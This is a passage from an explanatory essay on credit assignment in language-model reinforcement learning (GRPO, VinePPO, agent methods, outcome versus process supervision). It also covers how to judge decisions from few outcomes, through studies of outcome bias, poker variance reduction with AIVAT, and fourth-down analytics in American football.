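| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
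| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Larger groups help with hard problems. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 64 answers has a 47% chance of containing at least one that is right. But larger groups don't help if the model never solves the problem. Problems also stop being useful for training once the model has learned to solve them every time.

### Supervision through a straw

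Andrej Karpathy, whose 2016 essay explained policy gradients with the game of Pong, criticised training language models on final results in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared it to sucking supervision "through a straw". A model may work on a problem for a long time and receive a single mark at the end, which the training program applies to everything it wrote. If the model tried two wrong approaches before it found the right one, training reinforces all three.

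An example in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of this credit is wrong. A model had to find a/b, given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is a pure imaginary number. At the start, it had a 40% chance of solving the problem. The researchers estimated how this chance changed after each of the model's five steps. The last column shows the credit the answer would get, before dividing by the standard deviation, if the group's average mark were also 0.4.

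| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage of the step | Credit from the final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announces that it will expand the left side | 40% | 0 | +0.6 |
| 2. Writes the expansion correctly | 100% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3–5. Sets the real part to zero and solves | 100% | 0 | +0.6 each |

Only the second step gets the right credit. The other four get +0.6 when they should get zero, but these errors cancel for the same reason as in Go. After step 2 the model always succeeds, so any wording it chooses for step 3 gets the same +0.6, and no wording gains on the others on average. Credit for the wrong approaches that worried Karpathy also cancels, because they appear in failed answers too. If they make success less likely, they appear more often in failed answers than in successful ones, and their average credit is negative.

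Karpathy is right that each answer provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. He is therefore objecting that this training is inefficient, which doesn't show that it fails. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 demonstrated that GRPO and right-or-wrong marks on maths problems can produce a model capable of long chains of reasoning. The survey describes giving every token the same credit as a crude approximation that still works for shorter episodes.

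### What is different from Go

MENACE and AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even a random player sometimes wins. A model that chose its tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof, so all the answers in every group would be wrong. Training works because the model has already learned from human text and often solves problems before any reinforcement learning. One model trained by Kazemnejad and colleagues could solve 33% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, at the start. If those problems were all equally hard for it, only 4% of its groups of eight answers would be useless for training.

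Models can learn from a much lower starting success rate. Tan and colleagues quote results for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 4.1% of the time before training. At that rate, about 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success if all the tasks were equally hard. GRPO still raised the success rate to 72.8%. A higher starting rate still greatly reduces the training needed, as Li's chain of choices showed.

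A language model also faces many different problems, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Suppose it solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If the baseline is the overall average of 0.5, every result is 0.5 away, so the average squared distance is 0.25. With a separate baseline for each problem, this falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Averaging repeated attempts at each problem provides that baseline and removes almost two-thirds of this noise, without training a second network to predict how hard each problem is.

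Tan and colleagues point out that this baseline is right only at the start of an answer. In the example with complex numbers, it stays at 0.4 after step 2, even though the chance of success is already 100%.

Finally, most of what a model writes makes no difference to the result. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the advantage of steps in answers to a sample of MATH problems and found that most were at or near zero. With no opponent or dice, the variation in the result must come from the few steps that do matter. Those few are easier to detect than a subtle opening move in Go. But thousands of pushes on tokens that don't matter still add noise to the update. (Counting each token as a separate decision is not itself the cause, as Jang's correction made clear.)

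### Fresh continuations from each step

A program can have a language model redo the rest of an answer from any point by feeding it the text up to that point. VinePPO uses this to replace the final mark with a separate estimate for each step.

1. The model writes an answer, and the program divides it into reasoning steps.
2. From the end of each step, the model writes nine fresh continuations. The share that reach the right answer is an estimate of the chance of success at that point.
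3. The credit for a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. Every token in the step gets this credit.
4. The program updates the model on the original answer only, and discards the continuations.

The estimates are unbiased, even with a single continuation, but they are noisy. Suppose a step doesn't matter, so the chance of success is 50% before and after it. With nine continuations from each point, the credit for the step has a standard deviation of √(0.25/9 + 0.25/9) = 0.24, compared with 0.5 for the final mark minus the group average. The improvement is greatest once a problem is effectively solved, because then all nine continuations succeed and the later steps get exactly zero credit.

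Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with GRPO and with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the chance of success. They used two models and two problem sets, MATH and the easier, grade-school GSM8K. Each method trained on 64 answers per problem, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations.

| Model and problems | Before training | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
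| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

VinePPO beat GRPO by 5 to 10 percentage points and PPO by 1 to 5. The comparison with PPO is the cleanest test of credit assignment, because the two programs differed only in how they estimated the chance of success. The researchers had tuned the shared settings for PPO, which if anything favoured it. VinePPO also improved with more continuations per step. The small model reached 19.9% on MATH with one, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

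PPO's second network rated individual steps poorly. The researchers took five possible next steps from the same point, ran 256 continuations to find the best one, and checked whether the network rated it highest. For most of the training, the network did little better than a random guess. It was also less accurate towards the end of an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. PPO still did better than GRPO in all four tests, so even rough estimates of the chance of success may be better than none.

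The extra continuations made each round of training up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, and on MATH it matched PPO's best result in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the larger one. Kazemnejad and colleagues explain that the extra computation is worthwhile because a model that is already capable benefits from more accurate updates, whereas a program that starts from random play does better to collect more episodes than to perfect each update.

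Longer answers would require much more computation. If an answer has n steps of equal length, a continuation covers half the answer on average, so generating nine from each step adds about as much text as 4.5n full answers. That is 45 answers for 10 steps and 450 for 100. Longer steps would require fewer continuations, but each step's credit would then cover more tokens that made no difference.

### Credit for agents

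An *agent* is a language model that acts over many turns, for example by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Zhang says agents' episodes last 10–100 turns or more and often take 100,000–500,000 tokens. If only the final result is scored and one wrong command on turn 3 makes the episode fail, the dozens of correct commands that follow receive the same penalty as the wrong one.

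*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates credit for each action from attempts the model has already made, relying on situations that come up in more than one attempt. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to put a heated apple on a table. It picks up the apple in three of them, and two of those succeed. The other five attempts fail. The chance of success is therefore 25% at the start and 67% after picking up the apple, so that action made success 2.7 times as likely. The action gets positive credit in all three attempts, including the one that later failed, just as Black's excellent extension should have received credit even though Black lost the game.

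The ratio of 2.7 is the one that hindsight credit assignment estimates. Zhu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that this ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it, if each action always leads to the same situation and success depends only on the situation reached. The program estimates these chances from all the attempts together, with a discount for longer routes. It takes the logarithm of the ratio, compares it with the ratios for other actions from the same situation, and adds the result to GRPO's credit. On ALFWorld, its success rate was up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO's. Its lead over the best earlier method that gave credit for each step was at most 4.7 points.

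GraphHCA gives no extra credit to an action taken from a situation that occurs in only one attempt, so it depends on situations recurring across attempts. Situations do recur in a simulated kitchen with a limited number of rooms and objects. But two attempts at a long written proof will almost never contain exactly the same text, so GraphHCA would give the same credit as GRPO.

HCAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, doesn't need repeated situations. After a successful attempt, it gives the model the outcome and recalculates the probability of each action the model took. It then divides this hindsight probability by the average for the attempt, whereas true hindsight credit divides it by the action's original probability. As a result, HCAPO can rank actions wrongly. Suppose an attempt has two actions, and knowing the outcome raises the probability of the first from 98% to 99% and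 of the second from 30% to 60%. The true ratios are 1.01 and 2, so the second action should get more credit. HCAPO's ratios are 0.99/0.795 = 1.25 and 0.60/0.795 = 0.75, so it gives more credit to the first action, which the model was almost certain to take anyway.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO still reached 91.4% on ALFWorld, against 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it scored 73.8%, against 66.1% with GRPO, and needed about six actions per attempt instead of eight. But Tan and colleagues copied the results for GRPO and other methods from earlier papers. They also list 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop for GiGPO, an older method that compares the outcomes of different actions taken after the same observation. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs.

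*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence about how much finer credit helps agents. Its method, GACA, mixes GRPO's credit with GiGPO's and relies more on GiGPO's when the model assigned its response a low probability, on the theory that such a response is more likely to mark a real choice between actions. The researchers trained several versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, changing only the mixture.

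| Source of credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Final result only | 85.9% |
| Comparison of steps only | 84.6% |
| Half of each | 93.1% |
| GACA's varying mixture | 96.9% |
| GACA's mixtures shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

GACA's 96.9% is 24.1 points above the published 72.8% for GRPO, but only 11 points above a version trained for comparison on final results alone. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from differences other than the method, possibly including longer training. Gains measured against published figures, as HCAPO's are, may be inflated in the same way.

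Combining credit from step comparisons with credit from the final result works better than using either alone. Comparing steps shows precisely where an attempt went right, but the comparisons rely on a handful of attempts and can group together situations with different histories. The final result is always available but doesn't show which steps helped. The evidence that GACA's varying mixture beats an equal one is weaker. GACA's lead was 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks, in a single training run, measured at the checkpoint that had scored best on those same tasks.

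These tests are also much shorter than many of the tasks that agents attempt. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps and GACA's WebShop tests allowed 15, while Zhang cites software engineering agents that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Fresh continuations are harder to use on such tasks, because feeding a model its earlier text does not restore the files it changed or the website it was using. The survey covers 56 credit-assignment methods but does not rank them, because their tests differ too much.

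### Is a mark for every step worth more?

People could also mark every step of an answer (*process supervision*) instead of relying on one mark for the whole answer (*outcome supervision*). Under outcome supervision, the learner still sees every step, but *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that the learner can judge a step only by comparing the results of episodes. Marking every step is expensive, so it matters whether the marks save enough episodes to justify the cost.

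Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it saves relatively little. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of n episodes. Each move in each position has its own fixed reward, but the learner sees only the total for each episode. It first finds the individual rewards that best fit the totals, as a shopper could work out prices from many receipts that list the goods but show only the amount paid. It then uses these estimates in any method designed for step-by-step rewards. When it predicts the average result of a new policy, its error is at most about

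H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

ignoring a constant factor. H is the horizon, |R| is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the old episodes cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy makes a move in a position and how often the old policy did.

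For a given accuracy, the number of episodes in this bound grows in proportion to H³. Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the number of episodes by eight, if C stays the same. This growth is fast, but much slower than the exponential growth that many researchers had expected.

Researchers had expected this because they thought the data had to cover whole episodes. Suppose an old policy made 20 two-way choices by coin toss and a new one always makes the right choice. The new policy makes each right choice twice as often, so if the positions don't depend on earlier choices, C = 2. But it plays the perfect sequence 2²⁰, or about a million, times as often. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller number is enough. Errors in the estimated rewards could cancel within one episode, with an early move rated too high and a later one too low. But many episodes reach the same position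 from different beginnings and continue to different endings, and the errors can't cancel in every combination.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to a learner that chooses what to try next. To get within ε of the best average result, their method needs at most about

C × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms. Here C describes how well the best possible single collection of data could cover every policy under consideration, and d is roughly the number of parameters needed to describe the rewards and values. The learner's set of candidate functions must include the true ones, and a larger set must contain the results of the calculations it makes with them. The bound is only about H times larger than a comparable one for step-by-step rewards.

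In the same paper, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can also be exponential. They construct a family of tasks with only two steps, in which the learner knows exactly what each action leads to and the rewards follow a simple formula with d unknown numbers. If the learner sees a reward for each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best result. If it sees only the total, the number of episodes any method needs grows exponentially with d, even to get within 0.1 of the best result.

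Learning from a total reward can be much harder than learning from the separate rewards that make it up. Suppose the reward for the first step rises steadily as a player gets closer to a hidden target, while the reward for the second falls by the same amount unless the player is almost there. A player who sees both rewards can follow the first one to the target. The total is the same nearly everywhere, so a player who sees only the total has to search blindly, and the number of places to search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the space.

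The results don't conflict, because they measure difficulty in different ways. The first two bounds depend on how much data it takes to cover the available choices. If that amount is manageable, totals are nearly as useful as separate rewards. The hard tasks have far too many choices to cover. Step-by-step rewards still make these tasks easy, because the learner can use the simple formula to skip most of the search, which it can't do when it sees only the total.

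Neither result settles whether people should mark the steps of a maths answer. In both papers, the step-by-step rewards add up to the final result. If a maths problem has only a final mark, every earlier reward is zero, so the learner would learn nothing new from seeing those rewards. A teacher who marks the second step as decisive gives a different kind of information, closer to an advantage.

Jia and colleagues also prove that exact advantages are safe to use as rewards for steps, but that values are not. Suppose a player always chooses a quiet opening, which wins 50% of games whatever he plays next. A gambit would win 20% with his usual follow-up and 70% with the right one. If each move earned its value, the quiet opening and the move after it would earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the gambit with the right follow-up only 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so he would stay with the worse opening. With advantages,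 the quiet opening earns 0 and the gambit with the right follow-up earns −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, which is exactly how much it raises his chance of winning. VinePPO's credit is an estimate of the advantage, so it approximates the safe kind of reward.

The coverage bounds are also much weaker for language models than for games. Jia and colleagues note that a model's position is all the text so far, so the last position contains the whole answer. In the example with 20 choices, C would then rise to about a million. But a pretrained model doesn't choose by coin toss. If it solves a problem with probability p, a policy that wrote only its correct answers would write each of them 1/p times as often. That factor is about three for a problem the model solves a third of the time and a thousand for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts, however long the answers are.

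## What can people conclude from the results of a few long games?

Someone who plays 100 long games a year would need about a century, or 10,000 games, to see the effect of Black's extension at move 15 in her own results. A program can play that many games in training. People usually have to judge a player, a coach or a doctor from a few results, and often from only one.

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change our minds. Suppose a decision wins 55% of games if it is good and 45% if it is bad, and we start out thinking that the two are equally likely. A win multiplies the odds that the decision is good by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and a loss divides them by the same number. After several games, therefore,

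odds that the decision is good = (0.55/0.45)^(wins − losses).

| Results | Wins minus losses | Probability that the decision is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 game | 1 | 55% |
| 6 wins in 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 10 wins in 10 | 10 | 88% |
| 55 wins in 100 | 10 | 88% |
| 60 wins in 100 | 20 | 98% |

A good decision leads to only one more win than loss in every ten games, on average, so it takes roughly 150 games to become 95% sure that the decision is good. Even a good decision would lead to ten straight wins only about one time in 400, so such a streak may be a sign of weak opponents, which the calculation leaves out.

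Other evidence can easily outweigh one result. A coach who was 90% sure the decision was good after studying the position should still be 88% sure after a loss.

A single result is strong evidence of a bad decision only if good decisions hardly ever lead to it. Suppose careful safety decisions lead to an accident on one flight in 1,000, and careless ones on one flight in ten. If we thought careful and careless decisions equally likely, one accident should make us 99% sure that the decision was careless. One flight without an accident should lower the probability of a careless decision only from 50% to 47%. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, accept that someone who knows nothing else about a space-shuttle accident can reasonably suspect bad decisions.

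### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knows about it. Baron and Hershey tested for this by giving students all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the probabilities, and then the result.

In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died, although they knew about the 8% risk in both versions.

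| Experiment | Students | Decisions | Scale | Average gap between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 medical cases | −3 to +3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 41 | 12 medical cases | −30 to +30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | 16 gambles | −30 to +30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | 12 medical cases | −30 to +30 | 2.9 |

Hidden information could matter least in the gambles. In one, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to gamble at +7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated his decision at +15.1 if the gamble would have lost and +9.3 if it would have won.

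Most students agreed that results should not count. In the first experiment, the researchers asked eight students about this, and seven said they should ignore the result, but those seven still showed the bias. In the fourth experiment, students also predicted how competent the physician would be in future. Even those who thought the result was irrelevant predicted lower competence after a bad result.

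In a fifth experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with each red card winning them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the mixture in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and switched to the half-red deck for the second draw. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet the students trusted the classmate more after the worse decision. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

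In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Many of the original students had copied their earlier answers, so this time each person saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. Unlike the students, most of these people thought the result should count. Among the 44 people who thought it shouldn't, the average rating was still higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). The replication used only one medical case and didn't include a version without a result, so we can't tell from it whether successes raise ratings or failures lower them.

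Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn to judge decisions by results because this is usually a good rule, and then apply it where it doesn't work. A bad result may also draw attention to the arguments against a decision, but Baron and Hershey found only partial evidence for this. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss even when it was so narrow that they could learn little from it.

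Lewis and Simmons (2019) found a related error in decisions about the future. People were more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances were already high. Lewis and Simmons suggest that people value an improvement less when they expect to fail anyway. But an improvement of five percentage points adds five wins per 100 games whether a player starts from 10% or 80%.

### How many hands does a poker player need?

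*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) provides figures that can be used to estimate how many hands it takes for luck to even out in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In a million hands between two copies of a program, the result of a hand had a standard deviation of 25.96 chips, or about 13 *big blinds*. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.

Suppose a modest winner makes two big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.02 per hand. By the same reasoning as for Go, her total winnings equal one standard error after (13/0.02)² hands, or about 420,000. After 1.7 million hands, they equal two standard errors, which is enough to distinguish her fairly reliably from a player who breaks even. The last two columns of the table show how much the number of hands needed falls if we correct the results for luck, as explained below.

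| Big blinds won per 100 hands | Hands for two standard errors, counting chips | Correcting for the cards | Correcting with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67,000 | 45,000 | 6,600 |
| 5 | 270,000 | 181,000 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 million | 1.1 million | 164,000 |

Even the top row involves many hands of poker. Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that players regard ten big blinds per 100 hands as immense.

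These figures come from programs, and results spread differently in other styles and forms of poker. But the figures fit a well-known match in 2015, in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by just over nine big blinds per 100 hands. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 80,000 hands is 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so the loss was about two standard errors. Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance, although professionals consider such a margin huge.

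### Taking luck out of the result

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) reduces the number of hands needed by estimating how much of each result was luck. For every random event, it compares the hand's estimated value after the event with the average estimated value over all the event's possible outcomes, and subtracts the difference from the result.

Suppose a player has a one-in-five chance of getting the card she needs. We estimate beforehand that her hand will be worth +40 chips if the card comes and −10 if it doesn't, so its average value is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0.

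- If the card comes and she wins 45 chips, 40 of them count as luck and AIVAT records +5.
- If the card doesn't come and she loses 10 chips, the whole loss counts as bad luck and AIVAT records 0.

The recorded results average 0.2 × 5 = 1 chip, the same as the real ones (0.2 × 45 − 0.8 × 10 = 1), but they vary much less. The estimate of 40 was five chips too low, but this didn't change the average, because the corrections average zero whatever the estimates are, as long as we know the probabilities. Bad estimates only remove less noise. A baseline in REINFORCE works for a similar reason.

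AIVAT applies the same correction to a program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. The opponent can't see the program's cards and so would have acted the same way whatever they were. AIVAT can therefore average over all the hands the program might have held, weighting each by how likely the program was to hold it and bet as it did.

In the million-hand test, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, from 25.96 chips to 8.10, so reaching the same conclusion takes about a tenth as many hands. That test used value estimates from a very crude simplification of the game. In a tiny form of poker where the researchers could calculate nearly perfect estimates, AIVAT removed more than 99% of the standard deviation. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method was even more effective in DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

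The method helps much less in a game between two people, because nobody knows how likely each player is to choose each action. It can then correct only for the cards. That correction cut the standard deviation by 18% and the number of hands needed by a third, but a modest winner would still need more than a million hands.

The correction can reverse the apparent result. Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands at tables with five human players, lost chips overall, but AIVAT showed that it was the better player. Kim and Sandholm warn that this works only if the value estimates are fixed before anyone looks at the results. To show why, they adjusted the estimates to fit the Pluribus hands. One set made all 14 players appear to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, they could produce overwhelming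 statistical evidence that any player they chose had won, or had lost. People who decide what was luck after they know who won can likewise justify either conclusion.

### Fourth downs in American football

A football coach has even fewer results to learn from than a poker player. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On fourth down, the coach can try for a field goal worth three points, punt the ball downfield to the other team, or "go for it" and risk giving up the ball where it is. Suppose going for it raises the chance of winning by four percentage points compared with kicking, and a coach makes each choice half the time. In evenly matched games, he would need about 625 such decisions for that four-point gap to equal one standard error, which would take 37 seasons of 17 games at one decision per game.

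Analysts therefore pool the records of all teams. They train a model to estimate the chance of winning from information such as the score, the time left and the position of the ball, then recommend the choice with the highest estimate. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) examined how trustworthy this advice is. Its data included 229,635 first-down plays from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result.

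Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) measured the effect of this sharing in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, using a simple version of football for which they could calculate the true chance of winning. The ball moves one step left or right at random on each of 56 plays, a touchdown scores one point, and a coin toss settles ties. A model trained on 4,101 whole games was only as accurate as one trained on 56% as many plays whose results were independent. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%.

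Plays in the same game share a result, which reduced the effective amount of data by nearly half. Each game still provided more information than a single play would, because games pass through different situations. A model that learned from every play did much better than one that learned from one play per game. The model's bias was much worse early in the game. Large early leads are rare, and Brill and colleagues suggest that late situations are also easier to connect to the final result.

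The 90% ranges for the chance of winning, calculated the usual way, contained the true value only 60% of the time. To contain it 90% of the time, the ranges had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average. The researchers expect real football to be harder, because it has far more possible situations.

For the real game, Brill and colleagues randomly resampled the original records 101 times, trained a model on each sample, and counted how many models gave the same decision. In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots were four points behind, with three yards to gain, 17 yards from the end zone. A popular public model estimated that going for it added 3.6 percentage points to their chance of winning. Brill and colleagues' model estimated a gain of 1.1 percentage points, but 44% of the retrained models rated a field goal higher, and the range for the gain was −4 to +5 percentage points.

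An analysis of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 identified the best choice with confidence in 48% of them and left it uncertain in 27%. The estimated gain was below four points in 87% of decisions. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, since retraining the models doesn't reveal errors they all share. For example, none of them accounted for which play the coach had in mind.

Records of thousands of games can still show that coaches as a group are too cautious, even though the right choice in many individual decisions remains in doubt. Among the decisions that Brill and colleagues were confident about, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it.

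### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments, where people get accurate feedback on situations like those they will face later, from *wicked* ones, where the feedback is missing or misleading. His example of a wicked environment is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues and was spreading the disease with his hands, but every correct prediction made him surer of his skill.

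The physician's problem was bias, so seeing more patients could not have corrected him. A Go player who keeps trying different openings has a problem with noise. Her results are unbiased, so she could learn which openings work best from enough games, but she will never play that many. A coach who always kicks on fourth down has a problem more like the physician's, because he never sees what would have happened if he had gone for it.

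Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skill of experienced firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen or what will work, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence cannot make up for a lack of either. A situation can meet the first condition even when luck affects the outcome. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where good play reliably improves a player's chances although any hand can go wrong.

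These conditions imply that the same person can have reliable intuitions about one part of a game and unreliable ones about another. A Go player who misreads a fight usually finds out within a few moves, and she may have several fights in a game. Her opening gets only one result per game, which comes 200 moves later and also depends on everything else that happened. If her intuition about openings is good, it probably comes more from teachers, other people's games and analysis of the positions that followed than from her own wins and losses.

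### Judging the process or the results

Judging people by a few results often rewards the wrong people. Suppose one coach wins 55% of games and another 45%, with equally good teams. Over a season of 17 games, the worse coach will finish with more wins about 22% of the time, and they will tie about 12% of the time. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing the decision as it looked at the time, particularly after a bad result. They also warn that knowing about outcome bias isn't enough to remove it. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), a review of basketball research, similarly says analysts should check that the information was available when the decision was made, and should not treat a good result as evidence that their advice improved the decision.

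Results are hard to replace as evidence because the decision maker can't easily explain them away. A physician may have known something that the records don't show, or may only claim to have known it. Baron and Hershey accept that we sometimes have to judge by results for this reason, especially when people have a motive to mislead us about what they knew. They add that punishing worse consequences more heavily can make sense, because the harm is a clue to how negligent someone was.

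A process standard also needs results to support it. The standard for fourth downs comes from a model trained on wins and losses, so an analyst who criticises a coach for a punt that looked sound is still relying on results. Those results come from thousands of games across all teams, not just that coach's season, so the reasoning isn't circular. Unlike a single season, that many games can test whether a kind of decision is good, which lets the analyst judge the coach's choice regardless of what happened next.

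A process standard deserves only as much trust as the results it is based on. Brill and colleagues would judge coaches only on decisions where the evidence is clear. Most business and political decisions have no comparable record of results, so a process standard for them may be little more than convention. Following it may protect a person from blame without improving any decision.

Even a good standard can leave out relevant information. A coach who departs from it may know that his kicker is injured, or he may just be cautious. His results could eventually show which, but this would take many games. If his departures raised the chance of winning by an average of five percentage points, he would need about 100 of them for the gain to equal one standard error, even if the model's estimates were exact. It is quicker to ask him for his reasons, preferably before the play.
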